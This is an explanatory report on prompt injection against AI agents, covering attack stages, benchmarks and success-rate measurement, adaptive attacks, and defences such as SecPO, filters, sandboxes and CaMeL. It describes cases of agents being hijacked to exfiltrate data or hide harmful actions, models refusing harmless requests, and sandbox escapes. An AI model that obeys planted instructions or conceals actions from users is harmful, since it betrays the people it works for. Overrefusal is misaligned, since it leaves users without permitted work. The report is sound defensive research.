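| Actions on objective | The agent does what the attacker wanted | 36 |

The account is useful because it shows defenders more than one point at which they can stop an attack. A company that fails to block an injection might still prevent the agent from saving it, or notice an assistant copying a received message into its outgoing mail. The account also draws attention to command and control, which a study of single injections would miss. In an October 2024 demonstration, researchers planted a memory that made ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new instructions from a page the attacker could edit. The attacker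 could then change the attack's goal without another injection.

The number of stages is a poor measure of how serious an attack is. The attack on the office worker's inbox, for example, would do all its damage without privilege escalation. Brodt and colleagues report that attacks with four or more stages rose from none in 2023 to seven in 2024 and fifteen in 2025–2026. But agents gained memory and more tools over the same period, so researchers had more stages to demonstrate. The definitions are also broad. EchoLeak counts as persistent because the email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, and some cases counted as lateral movement involve an agent abusing its permissions without infecting another agent.

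The later stages have all appeared in demonstrations, but there is much less evidence of criminals reaching them. Researchers carried out many of the 36 cases themselves. In the case that Brodt and colleagues describe as the first real financial loss, someone talked an AI agent called Freysa into handing over $47,000. That attack had only three stages and did not persist or spread. Since then, the ClawHub campaign has targeted agents' memory files, and the Grok theft has passed from one agent to another. No case on the paper's list has more than five stages, and the two with command and control did not spread.

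## How resistance to prompt injection is measured

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. If a tester sends the email assistant 200 messages like the stranger's, and the assistant forwards the bank's message twice, the rate is 1%. Published rates for prompt injection range from 0% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests rather than between the agents.

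Two rates are comparable only if the tests used the same tasks, attacker goals, attacker knowledge, number of attempts, and rule for judging success. Studies rarely match on all five. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) draws on a study of 14 models to propose an adaptive method that isolates one variable at a time.

### Pairing the user's task with the attacker's

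Many tests follow the design of AgentDojo, a simulated environment from 2024 in which agents work with email, a bank, a travel-booking service and Slack. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, explain how it works:

1. The tester chooses a task for the user, such as summarising unread emails, and a task for the attacker, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server.
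2. The test software places the attacker's text where a stranger could have written it, for example in the body of an email.
3. The agent starts on the user's task and calls tools, which change the simulated environment.
4. Programs inspect the result to see whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

AgentDojo has more than 900 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used only the 144 banking pairs, which combine 16 user tasks with 9 attacker's goals. They tried four styles of attack on each pair, which gave 576 cases per model.

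Each case has four possible outcomes. For the inbox, they would be:

| | The bank's message stays in the mailbox | The assistant forwards the bank's message |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is good | Secure and useful | Deceived, and the worker may notice nothing |
| The summary is missing or wrong | Secure but useless | Deceived, with a visible sign that something went wrong |

Testers need both scores because an assistant that refuses to open any mail would have an attack success rate of zero. An agent can also look secure because it lacks the skill to finish the attacker's task. To check for this, AgentDojo's software gives the agent the same task as an ordinary request from the user. Low skill gives an agent little protection, though. The nine small open models that Zhu and colleagues tested completed between 25% and 62.5% of the users' tasks, but attackers hijacked them in 82% to 100% of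 cases.

INFUSE, the benchmark in which Nguyen, Guo and colleagues hid instructions in files and program output, applies the same idea to longer tasks. It has 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or deploying a system, and 56 attack scenarios, which range from stealing credentials to installing unverified software. The agent types one command per turn on an isolated machine. To separate the effect of an injection from the difficulty of the task, Nguyen and colleagues collected 720 runs without attacks and 41,824 runs under attack, some of them with defences in place. They ran each combination of model, task and attack only once, so the averages are much more reliable than any single result.

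A program and a language model each scored every run. The program looked for specific evidence, such as a changed file or a request to the attacker's server, and found that 15.4% of attacks succeeded. The model read the record of each run and put the figure at 19.6%. It counted any run in which the injection influenced the agent's actions, which probably explains some of the gap. A program can miss a success that its author didn't foresee, and a model can misread what happened, so neither figure is definitive.

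The software around the model also affects the results. Nguyen and colleagues found that models that took more steps on clean tasks tended to have higher attack success rates (a correlation of about 0.5), but found no such relationship among runs of a single model. They recommend reporting the task, the software and the step limit alongside the model's name.

### One competition, several rates

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these tests, a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran it on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In each scenario, a participant controlled one passage of outside content, such as part of an email. Participants could read the conversation up to that point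 and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The agent then had one turn to respond.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. A program usually checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

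Those rates depend on what Dziemian and colleagues chose to count. Their data also support quite different figures:

| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| All models: successes as a share of all attempts | 3.2% |
| All models: successes as a share of the attempts that participants submitted for judging | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: harmful action carried out and hidden from the user | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: harmful action carried out, hidden or not | About 16% |
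| Claude Opus 4.5: successes as a share of attempts | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 35% (13 of 37) |

These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. If the email assistant forwards the bank's message and then mentions this in its summary, the competition's rules would count the attack as a failure, even though the stranger has the message. The 16% is therefore the relevant figure for a company worried about theft. The last two rows describe the same model and the same attacks. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 will almost certainly fail, but a large group of people who could keep trying succeeded in about a third of the scenarios.

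Vulnerability also varies with the kind of work. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% when it operated a computer through the screen and 8.9% when it called tools. Across all the models, tool use was the most vulnerable setting, at 4.8%, and coding the least, at 2.5%. Dziemian and colleagues suspect the coding rate was lower partly because they based the coding scenarios on real transcripts, which may resemble the examples developers use in safety training.

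Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-authored the paper, and AI developers helped sponsor the competition. But participants saw the models only under random names, which makes favouritism less likely. A more serious limitation is that participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, because most models faced a similar number of attackers and their order stayed largely stable throughout.

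Dziemian and colleagues found no significant link between a model's resistance and its score on a test of scientific knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on that test, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. A model's developer and training seemed to matter more than its general ability.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each injection attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% per attempt, that chance is about 63% for 100 attempts and about 95% for 300.

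Real attempts are not independent, because some targets are much easier than others. Suppose one company in ten runs an agent that obeys 10% of injected emails, and the agents at the other nine never obey any. The average rate is still 1%. But an attacker who picks one company at random and sends it 100 emails has only about a 10% chance of success, because the attack is almost certain to work at a vulnerable company and can't work at any other. If the attacker instead sends one email to each of 100 companies picked at random, the chance is 63% again. The formula is therefore more accurate for an attacker who will accept any victim than for one who wants a particular company.

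Results for Anthropic's models fit this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark that used very strong attacks. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the screen without extra safeguards. TechFeed, a Japanese news service, summarises figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from a newer Gray Swan benchmark. The fourth column shows the formula's prediction based on the single-attempt rate.

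| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is lower than predicted every time, most likely because some attacks or scenarios almost never work, however often the tester tries. This is only mildly reassuring, because repeated attempts still raised the success rate from 4.7% to 63%.

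The true risk can also be higher than the formula predicts, because attackers learn from their failures and can reuse a method that works. In the competition, successes against most models rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. For several models, though, they began to rise faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had found an effective approach and were applying it elsewhere. One template, with only small changes of wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Defenders can learn too. A company that notices the first ten hostile emails may block the sender before the eleventh, but a test that allows 200 unblocked attempts doesn't account for this.

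### Why fixed test sets flatter defences

The easiest way to test an agent is to run it against a fixed list of attacks. Testers can then compare models on the same attacks and see whether an update has made an agent less resistant. But the test only measures resistance to existing attacks, often written for older models. Developers can train a model on similar examples or adjust a filter until it catches everything on the list, but a real attacker can study the finished defence and write a new attack.

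A fixed test can greatly overstate a model's resistance, because its difficulty depends heavily on which models its attacks were developed against. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on every model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A test built from those attacks alone would have given Opus a perfect score, although participants had already beaten it in 13 scenarios. Attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models.

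An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises to get past a specific defence. Hofer and colleagues automated this process for 80 pairs of tasks in AgentDojo and compared two methods. The first needs access to the target model's internal workings, which it uses to calculate which changes to the text will make the response the attacker wants more likely. The second only needs to query the target model. It uses one language model to write attacks and another to score how close each came to working, and the attack-writing model then uses the scores to write better ones.

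On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the second method succeeded 45.2% of the time and the first 24.1%, even though the first had much more information about its target. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to the first method being unstable on a limited computing budget.

GPT-5 was far more resistant. Attacks developed on small models did not work on it, so testing it only with those attacks would have made it look almost immune. When the second method could query GPT-5 directly, about 5% of the attacks it produced succeeded. Hofer and colleagues also found that attacks developed without knowing the user's exact task worked at least as well as those written for one task. An attacker may therefore need less inside knowledge than the competition's participants had.

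Even an adaptive test can underestimate an agent's vulnerability if the attacker is weak. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments, more capable models wrote better attacks, but some models with strong safety training refused to write any. If a developer uses one of those models as the attacker, a low success rate may be partly due to the attacker's refusals.

The best-known evidence on defences comes from Nasr and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tested adaptive attacks on published defences that had performed well in their creators' own tests. Most of the defences failed. Dziemian and colleagues cite the paper as showing that adaptive attacks can easily bypass defences reported to have a 0% attack success rate. The original tests may have been careful, but they measured attackers who did not know about the defence, whereas anyone who attacks a published defence can read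 how it works. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, also concluded from its own experiments that evaluations of agent hijacking need to be adaptive.

The two kinds of test can produce very different results for the same model. On the newer Gray Swan benchmark, which TechFeed describes as 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8. According to VentureBeat, an adaptive attacking tool, also from Gray Swan, succeeded against the model on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment. The scenarios differed, so adaptation may not account for the whole gap. But a buyer who saw only the lower figure would know little about how the model responds to an attacker who adapts.

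### What the developers report

A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards contain unusually detailed results for prompt injection, with separate figures for different settings, numbers of attempts and safeguards. Quoting only one figure can mislead readers, because a model's resistance can vary widely between settings. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through the screen, at least one attack had worked by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

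Comparisons between system cards can also mislead. In coding, the attack success rate was zero for Opus 4.6, but 7.03% without safeguards and 2.09% with them for the newer Opus 4.8. A stronger attacker or harder scenarios could produce this rise even if the model had not become weaker.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, a large improvement in the setting where agents have the most access to their users' accounts. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that users will face, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

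Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that the model is more resistant to prompt injection than its predecessor, Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 performed as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reports, but that in some circumstances it is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak point as text that staff paste in themselves. A test that hides attacks only in web pages and tool results would miss this weakness, because pasted text reaches the model in the user's own message.

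Prompt injection results for one model don't carry over to another from the same company, so a company that moves its agent from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 needs results for Fable 5.2 itself. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and it is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 has strong additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but these aren't evidence that it resists prompt injection.

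OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show why tests should measure direct and indirect injection separately. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model rarely failed when attackers prompted it directly, but failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. A single average would hide the weakness to indirect attacks, which matters more for agents.

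*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, is built around long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an interest in finding attacks that others miss, but if its claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon got perfect scores on the other benchmarks even though attackers could still deceive it.

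### What a low rate is good for

Attack success rates are most useful for comparing models that faced the same test. In the competition, an attempt against Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 17 times as likely to succeed as one against Claude Opus 4.5. A company that chose Opus over Gemini for an agent that reads strangers' email would have good reason to expect fewer successful attacks, even if neither model's rate in practice matched its rate in the competition.

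The rate is much less useful as a forecast. Dziemian and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound for attacks in a single turn, because participants knew more about the agent than most real attackers would. This is a reasonable argument about knowledge, but participants were competing for shares of $40,000 over three weeks, and someone who wants access to a company's payments could have more to gain and more time. A method discovered after the competition would also raise the rate for everyone who learned it.

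A test also cannot predict how many attacks a company will receive. Suppose strangers send the online shop's support agent 200 hostile tickets a month, and each has a 0.5% chance of working. On average, one will succeed every month. If the shop receives only two hostile tickets a month, it can expect one success in about eight years. The searches of the public web suggest that serious attempts are still rare there, but the shop would need its own records to know how many hostile tickets it receives.

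The developer's figure also comes from its own test of the model, while the shop runs that model with the shop's own tools, instructions and safeguards. A more informative test would use the shop's actual agent and give an attacker who knows its setup many attempts. The tester should count every refund or leaked record, whether or not the agent mentions it to staff. The attacks should include false claims as well as commands, since Zhang and colleagues found that false claims got past one defence about five times as often. The tester should also check that the agent still answers honest customers, because a defence that blocks every ticket containing a request would be useless for support.

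Even a good result from that test wouldn't justify giving the agent access to all 50,000 customer records, because the rate doesn't measure how much damage a single successful attack would do.

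## Defences: resistant models, filters and limits on what an agent can do

Developers can make an injection less likely to succeed by training the model to resist it and by filtering what the model reads. They can also limit the harm from a successful one with permissions, sandboxes, human approval, and designs that keep untrusted text away from the agent's planning. Training and filters depend on a model judging text correctly, so an attacker can look for text that it misjudges. Most of the limits don't have this weakness, because ordinary software enforces them without interpreting the text.

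### Training a model to rank its instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to rank instructions by source. The operator's system prompt ranks first, the user's messages second, and text from tools and documents last. If an instruction in an email conflicts with the user's request, the model should follow the user. It may still follow instructions in a document that are consistent with the request, such as the oven temperature in a recipe. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have adopted hierarchies of this kind.

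A model can only rank its inputs if it can tell where each one came from. StruQ, a method from 2025, puts untrusted data in a separate type of message. In the inbox example, the worker's request would go in a user message and the five emails in a data message. Well-written software prevents text in an email from ending the data message and starting a user message. But an email can still contain text that imitates the markers separating messages, so the model must also be trained to treat only the real markers as boundaries.

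SecAlign and its successor, Meta-SecAlign, teach this with pairs of responses:

1. Take an ordinary training example that contains a user's instruction and some data.
2. Insert an instruction from a different example at the start or end of the data.
3. Record how the original model answers the clean example. This is the preferred response.
4. Record how the original model answers the inserted instruction. This is the rejected response.
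5. Train the model to favour the preferred response when it receives the version with the insertion.

Meta-SecAlign did well against fixed attacks, but the strongest adaptive attacks still succeed against it more than 95% of the time. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) blames its training objective and the weak attacks it was trained on. Sizhe Chen also led the work on StruQ and SecAlign, so this is partly a criticism of Chen's own earlier methods.

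The problem with the objective takes a little mathematics to explain. Let *a* be how strongly the model in training favours the preferred response, measured as the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Let *a*₀ be the same quantity for the original model. Meta-SecAlign uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ(β(*a* − *a*₀)),

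where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss is small once the model favours the preferred response much more than the original model did. But Meta-SecAlign measures *a*₀ on the input that contains the injection, and the original model is easy to deceive. SecPO measures *a*₀ on the clean input instead, so the standard is how the original model would have behaved if there had been no attack.

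Suppose the original model has *a*₀ = −50 with the injection and +50 without it, and training has brought the new model to *a* = 0, where it is equally likely to give either response. The loss is then only 0.007 under the old objective, so further training barely changes the model. Under SecPO it is 5, so training continues to push the model away from the rejected response.

Chen and colleagues used adversarial training to get stronger attacks. They attacked the model while it learned and trained it on the attacks that worked best. For each example, one language model proposed eight injections, the model in training responded to them, and another language model scored the results. The best injection was the starting point for the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model trained on the best one. Training a small Llama model this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end Nvidia chips.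 They then reused the saved attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B, which took seven hours on eight chips.

The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B. AgentDojo is the simulated office environment described earlier, and DTaP is a newer set of agent tasks with strong fixed attacks.

| Measure | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks that succeeded | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
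| AgentDojo, cases where one of up to 800 adaptive attempts succeeded | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, attacks that succeeded | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| DTaP, attacks close to the user's task that succeeded | 58.8% | 55.1% | 12.3% |
| AgentDojo, user tasks completed without an attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

Meta-SecAlign did well against fixed attacks but barely slowed a persistent attacker. SecPO's 8.8% is seven cases out of 80, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the improvement is far too large to be chance. SecPO achieved this although its training examples contained no agents or tools. The training also carried over to images, where none of the adaptive attacks worked.

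Those results came with almost no loss of ability on nine benchmarks. Other resistant models seem to lose more. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 completed 42 of 60 ordinary tasks on a benchmark called AgentDyn, one fewer than the untrained Qwen model and eight fewer than GPT-5.5. They attribute much of the shortfall to Opus refusing harmless requests.

Most attacks that still beat SecPO present an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one test, a user asked the agent to repair a programming environment. According to a file in the project, the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran a small program that used MD5, a weak method of computing a short fingerprint of data. The agent did both jobs. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might well have been satisfied.

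SecPO also relies on the agent being able to distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. This kind of training can't help much when staff paste a stranger's text into their own message, the weak point reported for Claude Opus 5.5. SecPO trains a model to ignore all injected instructions. The instruction hierarchy was meant to let a model follow only those that fit the user's request, but Chen and colleagues say that doing this reliably remains an open problem.

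### Filters and false alarms

A filter, or detector, is usually a small model that scores each tool result before the agent reads it. If the score is above a threshold, the software drops the result or stops the task. Filters are popular because a developer can add one without changing the agent or its model.

The main difficulty for filters is that almost everything an agent reads is harmless. Suppose one document in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 documents, it catches 95 of the 100 malicious ones and misses five. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 95 of its 1,094 alerts, or about 9%, are correct.

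The result depends heavily on how common attacks are and on the false alarm rate. Each row of this table assumes 100,000 documents and a filter that catches 95% of attacks.

| Share of documents that are malicious | False alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
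| 8 in 1,000,000 | 1% | Fewer than 1 | 1,000 | 0.08% |

The last row uses the rate at which Khodayari and colleagues found injections on the public web. An agent that browsed at random with this filter would see more than 1,000 false alarms for every real injection the filter caught.

False alarms also add up within a task. If the filter has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on each document, an agent that reads five emails has about a 5% chance of at least one, and an agent that reads 50 documents has about a 39% chance. Raising the filter's threshold reduces false alarms, but the filter will then miss more attacks.

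The 95% in this example is generous. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 detectors on the kind of text agents read. Liu ran the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and τ-bench, a customer service simulation, without using a language model, so the tool results were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data and ran the calls again. For comparison, Liu also tested the detectors on BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

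The table shows four of the detectors. The three middle columns give the share of attacks caught when the threshold is set for 1% false alarms. The last column gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that each detector would have blocked at its normal setting.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
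| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% | 0% |

PIGuard had the best score on BIPIA but was nearly useless on AgentDojo. At its normal setting, it classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with certainty. Liu traced the difference to training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full examples from BIPIA, although not the attacks in Liu's test. It also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of those attacks and 55.8% of the ones that were not in its training data, so training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs was trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions, and it did best on both agent benchmarks even though their attacks were not in its training data.

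A company choosing a filter should therefore test it on its own agent's tool results. False alarm rates are easy to measure this way, and they were fairly consistent across the two agent benchmarks. Catch rates are harder to measure and were less consistent. Even Liu's catch rates are upper bounds, because none of the attacks were adaptive.

Attacks that read like ordinary work correspondence are even harder to defend against. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 email that posed as a meeting follow-up and claimed the assistant was already authorised to send employee details to an outside system. The email worked in half of the tests. OpenAI reports that filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch such attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

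Willison calls a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security, since attackers will look for the other 5%. He is right if the filter is the only defence. But most injections found on the public web so far are crude attempts to replace the model's task, and a good filter could remove many of them with little effort. A filter would also be more useful if an alert led to something milder than blocking the task. For instance, the email assistant could lose its ability to send mail for the rest of the session and still finish the summary.

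### Permissions and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its job requires. This protects against a deceived agent only if something other than the model enforces it. SC Media explains that OWASP's 2025 guidance calls for narrowly scoped access tokens and for application code around each function the model can call. In the online shop, a ticket might persuade the model to request a £1,000 refund. Ordinary code would then look up the order, check that it belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket, and refuse any amount above what the customer paid.

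OpenAI compares this to the way companies manage customer service staff. A company expects some callers to lie, so its systems cap the refunds any employee can give rather than relying entirely on the employee's judgement. Other controls of this kind include access that expires after one use and a "logged out" mode, in which a browser agent works without the user's accounts. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* adds checking access rights before an agent retrieves documents from a store.

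A sandbox restricts the environment in which an agent runs. A coding agent's sandbox might contain only the project's files and allow connections only to a few approved sites. An agent that follows an injected instruction to read the developer's password file won't find it there, and any attempt to contact the attacker's server will fail.

Even when an agent runs in a sandbox, attackers may be able to use whatever connection its job requires, as Guan did when GitHub's Copilot agent published credentials through GitHub itself. The sandbox may also have bugs. Chen and colleagues cite a September 2026 report of two escapes from the sandbox of OpenAI's Codex. A sandbox also does little for an email assistant, because the assistant must have access to the mailbox that needs protecting.

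All these limits make an agent less useful. A coding agent that can't download packages will fail at many ordinary tasks, and a developer who keeps adding exceptions can end up with a sandbox that stops very little.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Permissions limit what an agent can ever do, and several designs also limit what it can do after reading untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

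One task shows how three of these designs differ. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker has added a line to the shared notes telling assistants to send the payroll file to an outside address and then delete the notes. An ordinary agent decides what to do after reading the notes, so if the line deceives it, it might send the file and delete the notes.

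**Plan-then-execute** fixes the list of actions before the agent reads anything.

1. The model receives the request and lists the tool calls it will need: read the notes, fetch one document, send one email.
2. Software runs these calls in order and rejects any others.
3. After reading the notes, the model fills in the document's name and Bob's address.

The planted line can't make the assistant delete the notes, because deletion isn't on the list. But it can still affect what the model fills in at the last step, so the assistant may send the payroll file to the attacker. The design works better when the user supplies the important details. If the user had typed Bob's address, software could have locked it into the plan, and the attacker would have had no way to receive the file.

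Willison (2023) proposed the **dual-model pattern** in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It divides the work between a privileged model, which can use tools but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software called the controller passes material between them.

1. The controller gives the user's request to the privileged model.
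2. The privileged model asks for the notes. The controller fetches them, stores them under the name $NOTES, and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the document's name and Bob's address in $NOTES. The controller stores the answers as $DOCUMENT and $ADDRESS.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch $DOCUMENT and send it to $ADDRESS. The controller substitutes the real values and runs the calls.

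The privileged model, which chooses the actions, never receives text from the notes, so the planted line can't redirect it. But the line can still make the quarantined model return the payroll file's name and the attacker's address. The privileged model will then send that file to the attacker, because it has no access to the contents of either variable. On this task, the dual-model pattern therefore gives no more protection than plan-then-execute. Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and proposed a system called CaMeL to fix it.

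**CaMeL** keeps the two models and adds a record of where each piece of data came from (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program, written in a restricted form of the Python language, before anyone reads the notes.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program line by line and calls the quarantined model to extract the document's name and the address.
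3. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording its source and who may read it. Because the address came from the notes, its tag records that too.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, this is a small function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".
5. The policy for sending email allows trusted recipients. For anyone else, the system can ask the user.

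The attacker's address isn't on the trusted list, so the agent can't send the payroll file there unless the user agrees. But a policy that checks only the recipient will still let the file go to Bob if the planted line changes the document and leaves Bob's address alone. The policy also has to check whether Bob is allowed to read the file.

None of these designs protects the content of what the assistant writes. If the user asks for a summary of the notes, the attacker can still make the summary false. Choosing between them also means deciding which tasks to give up:

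| Design | What the planted line can still do | Tasks it rules out or makes difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Trigger any tool with any details | None |
| Plan-then-execute | Change the document, the recipient and the message | Tasks where the next action depends on what the agent reads |
| Dual-model pattern | Change the document, the recipient and the message | Tasks where the planning model must understand the text, such as fixing a program from its error messages |
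| CaMeL | Change whatever the policies allow, or cause a request for approval | The same, and tasks whose data arrives in an unknown format |

Because CaMeL writes a program, it can handle some choices that a fixed list can't. A user might ask an assistant to check the rating of some shoes and buy another pair if the rating is below 4.0. The privileged model can write that condition into the program without knowing the rating. But the model has to know what the shop's data will look like, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was reasonably useful only after descriptions of every tool's output were added to the benchmarks. Planning ahead can work even when an agent operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that 79.4% of the branches in its plans depended only on values inside the plan.

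No planner can work out the steps in advance for a request such as "do what this email asks" or "fix the problem described in this issue", because the user has deliberately left the instructions to someone else's text. Many people want agents for this kind of work.

CaMeL also needs a capable model. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on 15 open models that are small by current standards (1.7 to 35 billion parameters). Attacks succeeded in 20 of 13,935 cases, compared with 2,322 for agents without a defence. But agents using CaMeL completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without it, and used more than three times as many tokens. On one model, 68% of runs never produced a working program. Larger models in the Gemma family wrote working programs far more often, so CaMeL probably impairs the best models less, but these tests don't measure that.

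Xu and colleagues also tested Progent, in which the agent's own model writes the rules about which tool calls to allow. Attacks succeeded 676 times. The software enforced the rules correctly, but many of the rules were wrong.

Their own design, CapLite, doesn't let the model write any rules. Before reading any tool results, it commits to every action that changes something, and it requires the user's request to contain each recipient, amount and destination. No attack in the test made it take an unauthorised action, and it used fewer tokens than an agent without a defence. But it completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks. It would also stop and ask the user to confirm Bob's address, which appears only in the notes.

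Agents with narrower jobs can be protected much better. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches a folder for invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no. An attacker who plants a malicious file can then only get it counted as an invoice, which a fake invoice would also achieve. A customer service agent that only chooses from a fixed menu of replies, and never reads the results of its actions, is safer still, but it can't do much.

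### Where approval fails

CaMeL and CapLite both leave their hardest cases to the user, as do many ordinary agents. Cyber Security News reports that OWASP wants a person to approve any sensitive action that the agent can't reverse. These safeguards depend heavily on how people respond to the requests.

Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. In a later test by Anthropic, few of the paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command, which supports his prediction. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, someone who approves everything without reading is right 99.9% of the time, and learns from each harmless request that reading them is a waste of effort. Frontier Model Forum members also worry that people who click through requests create only an "illusion of oversight".

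Even careful users can make the wrong decision, because an approval request may leave out information they need. In the meeting example, CaMeL would request approval to send the document to an unfamiliar address. But the user may not recognise Bob's address, since they told the assistant to look it up. If Bob is a new client, his real address would trigger the same request as the attacker's. The request would be much easier to judge if it also named the payroll file.

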